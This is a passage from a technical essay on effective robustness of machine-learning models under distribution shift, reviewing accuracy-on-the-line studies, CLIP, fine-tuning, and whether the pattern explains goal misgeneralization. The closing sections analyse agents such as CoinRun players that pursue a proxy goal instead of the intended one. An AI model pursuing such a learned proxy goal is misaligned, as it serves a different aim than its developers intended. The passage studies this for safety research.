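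In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared 55 pre-trained models with a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. None of the pre-trained models had an effective robustness (ρ) above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but some had a substantial ρ on a set of sketches. For several artificial shifts, training so many models was impractical, so the researchers fitted the line to a single model at different stages of its training, which gave a much narrower baseline.

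The ordinary models should also cover a wide range of accuracies, so Andreassen and colleagues added some very weak classifiers to theirs. They compared scales for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and found that a linear fit had an R² of 0.984 on raw accuracies, 0.995 on probit axes and 0.996 on logit axes.

Those differences are negligible in the middle of the range. For a network with an ID accuracy of 78.3%, the raw-accuracy formula of Recht and colleagues and the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues both predict 66.7% on ImageNet-V2. At an ID accuracy of 90%, however, the raw formula predicts 79.7% and the logit line 82.3%, so a model that scored 81% would have a ρ of +1.3 by the raw formula and −1.3 by the logit line. The best of the 204 models had an ID accuracy of 88.3%, so both predictions at 90% are extrapolations. This is a serious problem for studies of scale, because the largest model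 is usually the one that people most want to measure, and its ID accuracy is often higher than that of every ordinary model on the plot.

Small values of ρ mean little, even when there are many ordinary models to compare against. The 204 models include four separately trained ResNet50s with no robustness technique and with ID accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%. Their ρ on ImageNet-V2 ranged from −0.77 to +0.31. Across all the standard models, ρ ranged from about −0.9 to +1.0. Andreassen and colleagues call a ρ above one point high and exceedingly rare, but that is not far above what an ordinary model can reach by chance.

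Errors in measuring ID accuracy affect the predicted OOD accuracy more when ID accuracy is close to 100%. On the invented line, measuring a model's ID accuracy as 81% when it is really 80% raises the prediction by 1.2 points, while measuring it as 99% when it is really 98% raises the prediction by 2.2 points. The maximum possible ρ is also smaller near 100%. A model with 99% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 97.4%, so even perfect OOD accuracy would give it a ρ of only +2.6.

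Finally, calculating effective robustness requires knowing which data are in-distribution (ID) for each model. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that changing the ID test set could reverse which of two groups of models looked more robust. They proposed a baseline that uses several ID test sets.

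### Robust compared with what?

A model's ρ can change without any change to the model. If everyone adopted the technique behind the model with 90% ID and 85% OOD accuracy next year, models like it would become standard, and a newly fitted line would pass through it. Its ρ would fall from +3.6 to zero, though it would still classify 85% of the OOD images correctly. Taori and colleagues describe a large ρ as robustness beyond what standard models can currently achieve, so ρ depends on which models are standard at the time.

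They also have an absolute standard in mind, a classifier that loses no accuracy under the shift. This standard is fair for their natural shifts because people had checked that the images were labeled correctly, and human accuracy is similar on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. By that standard, even the models with the highest ρ are poor. The most accurate of the 204, an EfficientNet trained with an extra 300 million images, has a ρ of +1.1 on ImageNet-V2. The line predicted a loss of 8.6 points there, and the model lost 7.5, so it closed about an eighth of the gap.

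The difference between the two standards matters even more for goals. If every ordinary agent runs past a moved coin, the baseline on that test is close to zero, so an agent that goes for the coin on one level in five has a ρ of nearly +20 points even though it ignores the coin on the other four.

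## Why does the line appear, and when does it fail?

Effective robustness is a model's distance from a line, so it is meaningful only where a line exists. Researchers have two main explanations for the line, one about the shift and one about the models. Each assumes certain conditions, and the known failures mostly occur under shifts that violate them.

### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues found a simple setting in which a line has to appear. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. Examples of class y scatter around a centre yμ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centre by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ:

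μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy on familiar data is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Substituting the shifted centre and spread and taking the probit gives

probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

Without the last term, this would be an exact straight line with slope α/γ. The last term measures how far the random push points along the classifier's weights. When d is large, two directions picked independently are almost always close to perpendicular, and their overlap is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

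(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The simulation used d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar data is about 81.5% accurate on unfamiliar data. If σ is 1, the bound on distance from the line at 95% probability is about 0.004 probits, or less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With only 100 dimensions it would be 0.14 probits, which is more than five points near 50% accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other nonlinear models also followed the line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear models.

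The theorem requires Δ to be independent of θ, meaning that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the weights the classifier learned from the training data. If the direction did depend on the weights, the overlap could be as large as 1, which is about 316 times the simulation's value of 1/√d. A shift directly against a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would reduce its accuracy to about 65% instead of 81.5%. An equally accurate classifier with different weights would lose less, so ID accuracy would no longer determine OOD accuracy.

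Miller and colleagues give two ways the shift and the models can fail to be independent. An adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that hurts them, or a model's pretraining data can contain information about the shift, which may put the model above the line. Independence may also fail in goal tests, because a test that distinguishes between goals deliberately changes the feature that the agents may have learned to follow.

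### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, argue that the line appears because a more accurate image classifier gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one gets right. In every pair of the 66 ImageNet models they tested, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of images. In 76% of pairs, this happened on less than 5% of images.

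In the ideal case, a single ranking orders the images from easy to hard for all models, and each model gets every image right up to some point in that ranking. A model with 80% accuracy then gets the same images right as a model with 70% accuracy, plus a particular slice of harder ones. A distribution shift changes how common each slice is. If it changes all of them by about the same factor, each extra point of ID accuracy adds about the same amount of out-of-distribution accuracy, and the models lie on a line.

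Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra describe three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that are perfectly ordered in this way. Under a shift that greatly enlarges one slice and removes the other, they score 50%, 90% and 90%, so the middle model is 20 points off the line through the other two. In another example, the shift is as mild as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, but the three models make their mistakes independently. They score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% under the shift, which puts the middle model 16.3 points off the line. If the models had been ordered, the gap could have been at most 5.5 points.

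For models of these accuracies that overlap about as much as real ones do, Mania and Sra calculate that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. The real ImageNet models are much closer to their probit line, with a largest gap of about one point, so the theory explains a rough line better than it explains the precise one observed. Mania and Sra also leave open why the models are so similar, which could be due to the shared training data, the types of model, or something else.

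### Where the line blurs or bends

When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value of the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² of the line was only 0.44. They suspected the cause was the covariance, meaning how much the data vary in each direction and which pixels vary together. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas this noise is equally strong in all of them.

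The Gaussian setting shows why this matters. If the data have covariance Σ and the noise adds variance s² in every direction, a linear classifier's probit accuracy shrinks by the factor

1 / √(1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ),

which depends on its weights. Suppose two classifiers both have an ID accuracy of 90%, but one relies on directions with variance 1 and the other on directions with variance 0.1. Noise with variance 0.1 takes the first to about 89% and the second to about 82%. If the noise has the same covariance as the data up to a constant, every classifier shrinks by the same factor and the line survives. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93. Better ID accuracy is therefore a poor guide when a shift hits some of the features that models use much harder than others. They could not say in advance which shifts would do this,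 and had no theory for why artificial fog produces a precise line and plain noise doesn't.

The trend can also bend. According to Mania and Sra, Taori and colleagues found that two straight pieces fit the models fairly well on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs its makers described as natural adversarial examples. A bend matters for measuring robustness because a baseline fitted to weak models would mispredict strong ones. A bend can also be hard to see. On ImageNet-V2, a two-piece fit had an R² of 0.997, against 0.998 for the single probit line.

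A bigger failure occurs on Camelyon17, where a classifier must decide whether a patch of a breast tissue image contains a tumour. The out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from the training set and differ mainly in staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not narrow it. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it but did not eliminate it. Any baseline fitted to these models would put some effective robustness values 45 points apart at the same ID accuracy, compared with about two points for the standard ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2.

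D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, explain that training data often contain several features that each allow high ID accuracy, but only some remain reliable elsewhere. Training on ID accuracy does not favor the reliable ones, so two runs can rely on different features. Once models have high ID accuracy, raising it further stops helping, and selecting the right feature requires something else, such as extra supervision or a restriction built into the model. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training did not distinguish the coin from the right-hand end of the level.

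Curved trends appear when the shift changes the mix of groups in the data. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an early attempt to explain the line, treated each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images in different proportions. This produces a straight line if accuracy on one group is a linear function of accuracy on the other. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy on a majority group with accuracy on a minority group and found a "moon shape", a curve that turns upwards. The shape held across architectures, hyperparameters and training lengths. It was more pronounced when the training data had stronger spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that do not hold everywhere. According to Teney and colleagues, the two accuracies are negatively correlated among models on one side of a transition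 point and positively correlated on the other, so whether extra accuracy on the majority helps the minority depends on which side a model is on.

### When the shift breaks a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation can cause OOD accuracy to fall as ID accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues imagine two classes of object, each usually photographed against its own background, and a shift that swaps the backgrounds. Relying more on the background makes a classifier more accurate on the original images and less accurate after the swap.

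*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures this in a simulation. A shape feature predicts the label about 85% of the time. A colour feature agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, an ordinarily trained classifier had close to 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the shifted test data, while a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

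The simulation varied the data and not the model, but we can work out what a range of models would do at p = 0.98. Suppose a model follows colour on a fraction w of images and shape on the rest. Colour is right 98% of the time in distribution and 2% out of distribution, so in percentage points

ID accuracy = 85 + 13w and OOD accuracy = 85 − 83w.

These models lie exactly on a straight line that slopes downwards. Each point of ID accuracy gained by relying more on colour lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by about 6.4 points. Here the shift is not independent of the classifier, because it penalises reliance on the feature that training rewarded.

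Teney and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression. In their setting, some features have the same relationship to the target everywhere. Others are the target plus noise, and the strength of that noise differs between ID and OOD data. If the noise changes enough, giving the model one more of these noisy copies lowers its ID loss and raises its OOD loss. Scale could have this effect if a larger model learns more of the features that predict the label, since some of the extra ones may be spurious.

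They then found falling trends in real data, including Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), giving 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained about 24,000 more with an extra loss term that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. For most pretraining seeds, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The trend was faint among the ordinary classifiers and obvious among the diverse ones. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then declined. Beyond that peak, selecting classifiers for higher ID accuracy would lead to worse ones for the new hospital.

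Four of five other datasets showed inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees. These experiments used standard architectures and well-known training methods, without the extra loss term. On two of the datasets, WildTime-arXiv and waterbirds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy clearly differed from the one with the best OOD accuracy.

### Noise that models memorise

A spurious correlation doesn't always reverse the slope of the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, and gave some training examples the wrong label. The networks trained until they made no errors on the training set, so they also memorised the wrong labels. The test data had a weaker link between colour and label and no wrong labels. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training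 labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

They repeated this on satellite images, with a spurious link between region and label, using more than 400 networks of different architectures and widths. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the networks memorised them all, the correlation was negative. It was positive with clean labels, despite the spurious link, and weaker but still positive when networks saw the noisy labels without fully memorising them, because training stopped early, regularization was stronger, or the network was narrower. In these experiments, the spurious link did not make the correlation negative without memorised noise, and they also found evidence that the noise did not do so without the spurious link.

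A feature that truly predicts the label can't explain a wrong label. To fit it anyway, a network has to put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Small weights on many such features do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can push all of them in the wrong direction at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features with nonzero weight, a and b the smallest and largest sizes of those weights, c the strength of the shift's push against them, s the spread of the shift, and m the largest margin, meaning how far the classifier's score is from the decision boundary. If m is at most ack, then a positively classified example ends up on the wrong side of the boundary with probability at least

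1 − exp( −k (ac − m/k)² / (2s²b²) ).

In an invented example with a = b = 0.1, c = 0.5, s = 1 and m = 1, the bound guarantees an error rate of about 12% with 25 nuisance features and above 99.9% with 100.

Sanyal and colleagues ran a simulation with 300 features, only one of them relevant. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, more training data always improved ID accuracy, but it spread weight over more nuisance features and lowered OOD accuracy. With clean labels, more data improved both accuracies.

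They also varied the angle between the shift and the direction that hurts the classifier most. With noisy labels, the correlation was negative at angles below 45 degrees and became more positive as the angle approached 90. This fits Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues, because a random shift in a high-dimensional space is almost always close to 90 degrees from that direction. A harmful shift only has to point roughly against what the model has learned.

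### How common are falling lines?

Cases where more accurate models do worse under distribution shift because they have overfitted to spurious features seem to be rare on standard benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods for handling shifts across seven datasets. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which Teney and colleagues discuss at length, found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but none of these cases.

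Teney and colleagues reply that such studies chose their models in a way that hides the effect. When they kept only their own ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all the pretraining seeds together, the falling trends disappeared and the plot reproduced the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had reported on Camelyon17. Many studies also tune every model for ID accuracy first, which leaves out models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. This shows how earlier work could have missed falling lines, but not how many it missed, and Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency is difficult to estimate.

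Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the line to the test sets instead. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited show this correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. In the later version of the paper, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations.

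This argument weakens the inference that models with a clean line don't rely on spurious features, since a shift that leaves the spurious correlation intact would produce a clean line whether or not they do. It doesn't show that harmful shifts are common in practice. A benchmark with a clean line may be a fair sample of the shifts that models usually encounter and still be useless for finding out what they rely on.

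A benchmark average can also hide the problem. Suppose a ten-point gain in ID accuracy raises accuracy by 15 points on 60% of the OOD images and lowers it by 8 points on the other 40%. The overall score rises by 5.8 points, so the plot still shows an upward trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets like that 40%. They found some, occasionally more than half of the OOD set, where higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. Because the search was designed to find falling trends, these subsets are weak evidence about how often models fail in use, but some do correspond to recognisable groups. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a news article about the work, reports that chest X-ray models with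 better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

More data from the same source would not fix these cases. Teney and colleagues note that if cows appear mostly on grass in a set of photographs, they will also appear mostly on grass in a larger sample from the same source. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives a small illustration using coloured digits, with the usual link between colour and label reversed in the test. Adding another training source with the usual link left accuracy on the reversed test far below the typical accuracy. Adding a source with the reversed link brought the two accuracies much closer, as a few levels with a randomly placed coin did for the CoinRun agents.

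## What lifts a model above the line, and does scale alone do it?

Developers can scale up a model by enlarging the network, training it on more data of the same kind, or training it on more varied data. They usually do all three at once, so it's unclear which change produced a larger model's better results. Robustness researchers have tested the changes separately, mostly on image classifiers. Only more varied data has lifted models above the line, and it hasn't always done so.

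Enlarging a network moves it along the line, as Miller and colleagues saw when they varied model size on CIFAR-10. Taori and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet, where changing the architecture did not substantially improve robustness beyond what the gain in ID accuracy predicted.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of more data of the same kind by training models on subsets of ImageNet 2 to 32 times smaller than the full training set. In a separate experiment, they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes. The models' accuracy changed in both experiments, but their effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNet-V2 did not. However, all of these subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and they suggest that extra data might start to help only once ID accuracy has almost stopped rising.

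### Robustness techniques and very large datasets

Most of the 86 models with a robustness technique gained little or nothing on natural shifts, although many of the techniques worked on the artificial shifts they were designed for. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between ρ on artificially corrupted images and ρ on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05.

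Some of the models trained on far more data than ImageNet did better:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from a Google collection, JFT-300M | +1.1 |
| ResNet101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

These gains are small. The EfficientNet's gain makes up only about an eighth of the accuracy that the line predicted it would lose on ImageNet-V2. The two models that used JFT-300M differ in architecture and training method, so we can't tell from comparing them why one gained and the other didn't. But the comparison shows that 300 times more data is not enough by itself to lift a model above the line.

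The gains can be much larger under other shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues measured a ρ of up to +29.1 for models trained on extra data, though again not for all of them. A combination of two data augmentation methods reached +11.2 without extra data. Extra data probably helps more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2 because large web collections contain many drawings but few of the subtle differences that separate ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet.

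Some tests make stronger models appear suddenly robust. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings an improvement of at least 8% on ImageNet-A. Swag, a test of common sense in language, also excludes questions that existing models could answer. When it appeared, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering of this kind can produce tests that are hard only for the models that existed at the time. The same could happen with goals if researchers build a distinguishing test from one agent's failures and then use it on that agent's successors.

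### Why CLIP was above the line

The largest gains came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying photographs without training on the task, by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a duck", best fits the image. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6.

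CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its robustness. That left five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the training objective that rewards correct matches between images and text). The subsampling experiments had already provided evidence against the number of images, so Fang and colleagues tested the other four.

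To test the effect of language in training, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, which gave them a set with both class labels and natural captions. They then trained one network on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The two models followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

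They also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-style images and removing nearly all of the language. The images came from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class name. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness. Three other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet images, had little or no effective robustness.

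A higher ρ can be misleading. In more than a hundred experiments with prompts, some wordings increased CLIP's ρ, but only by making it much less accurate. Mixing in the answers of a random classifier had the same effect. For example, on the invented line used earlier, an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy scores 67.9% out of distribution. If we replace half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes, these accuracies fall to about 40% and 34%. The line predicts only 29.7% for a model with 40% ID accuracy, so the damaged model has a ρ of +4.3, even though its relative robustness (τ) is −33.9.

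Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is almost the only source of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. All their experiments point to the training distribution as the cause, but their controlled comparisons used much smaller datasets than OpenAI's proprietary one, so applying the conclusion to the original CLIP takes some extrapolation.

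### The choice of ID test set

CLIP learned from images across the web, so it is odd to treat ImageNet as its in-distribution (ID) data. Shi and colleagues tested how effective robustness (ρ) changes when the ID test set matches the training data of only some of the models. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models that they trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis was ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

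In an invented example, two models both score 67.9% on an OOD test. One was trained on ImageNet and scores 80% on ImageNet photographs and 75% on web photographs. The other was trained on web data and has the two scores reversed. Suppose the same line applies whichever set of photographs is the ID test. If ImageNet is the ID test, the line predicts 67.9% for the ImageNet model and 62.0% for the web model, so the ImageNet model gets a ρ of zero and the web model gets +5.9. If web photographs are the ID test, the ImageNet model gets the +5.9. Each model looks robust when the ID test is partly unfamiliar to it, because its lower ID score lowers its predicted OOD score.

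The remedy of Shi and colleagues is to predict OOD accuracy from both scores at once. With x as the accuracy on one ID test set and y as the accuracy on the other, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b ),

which is a plane instead of a line on logit axes. To fit it, they trained models on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two, so that the models covered many combinations of x and y. A plane with equal weights would give the two models in the example the same prediction, and therefore the same ρ.

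They applied this to YFCC and to LAION, another web dataset of images and text. The ρ values below are averages over four OOD test sets, including ImageNet-R and a set of sketches.

| CLIP models | ρ, ImageNet as the only ID set | ρ, two ID sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded, trained on YFCC | +6.0 | +1.3 |
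| Downloaded, trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The group fit the plane partly to models it had trained itself, so small gaps are less surprising for those models. The downloaded models are a better check because they were not used in the fit, and nearly all of their apparent gain disappeared too. Some gain remains on particular tests. On ImageNet-R, the downloaded LAION models still had a ρ of +7.5, down from +39.8 with ImageNet as the only ID set.

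Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. Like Fang and colleagues, they trace CLIP's advantage to its training data, but the two groups disagree about whether to call it robustness. Whatever it is called, the web-trained model is the better choice for classifying sketches. Most of its advantage disappears, however, when the question is how well a model copes with data unlike its training data, because more of the test was already familiar to it. Shi and colleagues doubt that these test sets are still fully out of distribution for models trained on so much of the web.

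The correction requires an ID test set for every training source, so the evaluator must know what data each model was trained on. Nobody outside the developer can do this properly for OpenAI's original CLIP or for most large language models. The method also assumes that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD set, and each additional source requires more trained models to fit the baseline.

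The same choice arises when testing an agent's goals. If a larger agent has trained on more varied situations than a smaller one, measuring its competence only on the smaller agent's training levels would leave out situations the larger agent finds familiar. The larger agent could then appear to pursue the intended goal more often than its competence predicts, because its training had already included situations like the test.

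### What fine-tuning does to the advantage

Developers usually fine-tune a broadly trained model on a narrower task before using it, which can remove some or all of the advantage.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a separate line, and even the amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning affected the trend. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the camera traps in the wildlife training set do, which would help with cameras in new places. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so this variety would be of little use for them. If the researchers are right, varied data helps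 when it varies in the same way that the test data differs from the training data.

They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, by allowing only answers that correspond to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These networks had trained on neither the original CIFAR-10 nor its rebuilt version, so their training did not favour either one. They still lost accuracy on the rebuilt set, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop comes partly from training on the ID data, which biases a model towards patterns that work better there than elsewhere, and partly from the rebuilt images being harder for current methods. CLIP was slightly above the ordinary line but below these networks. Training only a new final layer on CLIP brought it closer to the line than using it zero-shot.

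The two-set baseline also applies here. When Shi and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 as the ID test, ImageNet models had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +3.9 on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set. Adding ImageNet as a second ID test reduced it to +0.6.

Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ repeatedly while fine-tuning pretrained models and found that it fell almost continuously as accuracy rose. We would expect this if fine-tuning gradually replaces broad patterns with ones specific to the new training set. Part of the fall may also come from the choice of ID test, since fine-tuning trains the model on data that were previously foreign to it.

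Wortsman and colleagues proposed a way to keep some of the advantage, called WiSE-FT. It averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_pretrained + α · θ_fine-tuned,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move towards the fine-tuned network. Shi and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, using CLIP models that they had trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only ID test, the average ρ was −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and +8.3 with WiSE-FT. With two ID tests, the figures were +2.0 and +4.7. The averaged networks therefore kept a lead of 2.7 points under the stricter baseline, much of it on sketches and ImageNet-R. The group draws no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged network is.

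Developers also rely on fine-tuning to shape how a broadly trained model behaves for its users. None of these experiments measured goals, but they give a reason not to assume that a model keeps what it gained from broad pretraining after a narrow final stage of training.

### Language models and adversarial inputs

The language model results described earlier fit this pattern, since the curve Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted moved with the pretraining text and hardly at all with model size. The language models that Awadalla and colleagues tested without full fine-tuning may have been above the trend for the same reason as CLIP. The ID test was SQuAD, and only the fine-tuned models had been trained on SQuAD data.

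Adversarial inputs, designed to make a model fail, are a harder test than natural shifts. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that, without explicit safety training, larger language models are not consistently more robust to such inputs.

The image results have come up in a debate about whether scale will solve safety problems, in the online comments on Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. One participant argued that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary robustness and "does not simply go away on its own with scale". Another replied that we don't know this. They said that KataGo, a Go program that had lost to simple adversarial strategies, is tiny, with perhaps 10 million parameters. They added that the little research on scaling suggested that adversarial robustness improves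 with size, and that one theory implies that networks much larger than today's would be enough. On this view, the repeated failure of defences might only show that small networks can't be defended.

The first participant answered with plots from the accuracy-on-the-line research. On natural shifts, models trained on more data were above the curve, and CLIP was well above it. On adversarial perturbations, those models mostly did worse than expected, and adversarial training helped far more than additional data did. The participant concluded that adversarial robustness is not "a problem that would go away with scale alone".

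This is reasonable evidence that more data of the kinds people had tried did not make image classifiers adversarially robust. It is weaker evidence about larger networks. The participant acknowledged that the other side was talking about model size, and assumed that more model and more data should have roughly similar effects. That assumption is wrong for natural shifts, where enlarging the network left models on the line while varied data sometimes lifted them off it. The evidence from CLIP is also weaker than the plots suggested, because they used ImageNet accuracy as the only baseline.

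The exchange was about adversarial robustness. Extending its conclusion to alignment requires further argument, because a distinguishing test such as a moved coin is neither an attack on the agent nor a typical natural shift.

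## Does the capability explanation carry over to goal misgeneralization?

The research on classifiers suggests a simple explanation for why larger models might show less goal misgeneralization:

1. Larger models do better in distribution.
2. Performance under a shift follows performance in distribution.
3. A goal test, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved, is a shift of that kind.
4. Larger models will therefore do better on goal tests, even if they learn the same goals as smaller ones.

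If this argument works, a developer who sees the failure rate fall has learned nothing about goals.

Few people dispute that larger models do better in distribution, at least until scores approach the maximum. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance is strong for many image shifts, weaker for language, and absent or reversed on some datasets. The evidence for it comes from studies of classifiers and language models, so applying it to agents that act in an environment is already an extrapolation. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a test of which goal a model learned is a distribution shift like the others.

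### Goal tests target what the model may rely on

Miller and colleagues had to assume that the shift does not depend on the model's weights to prove that a line appears. A goal test deliberately breaks this assumption, because the experimenter guesses which feature an agent might be following instead of the intended goal, then separates the two. How much reward an agent loses then depends on what it learned. When the experimenter moves the coin, an agent that follows coins loses almost no reward, while an agent that runs right loses most of it.

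*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after training.

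A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere gets the best possible score on every non-distinguishing level and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training score is at most α below the best. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the optimum, and α is at most ε, it can stop at this one. After the shift, such a policy can fall short by more than β·C.

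With invented values of α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, two agents could be within 0.01 of each other in training and more than 0.5 apart on the goal test. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often training ends up at the proxy, which depends on what is easy to learn with that network and training method.

In the same work's experiments, agents often followed the proxy. They trained on randomly drawn levels, and the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, and in a task with keys and chests, they followed the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

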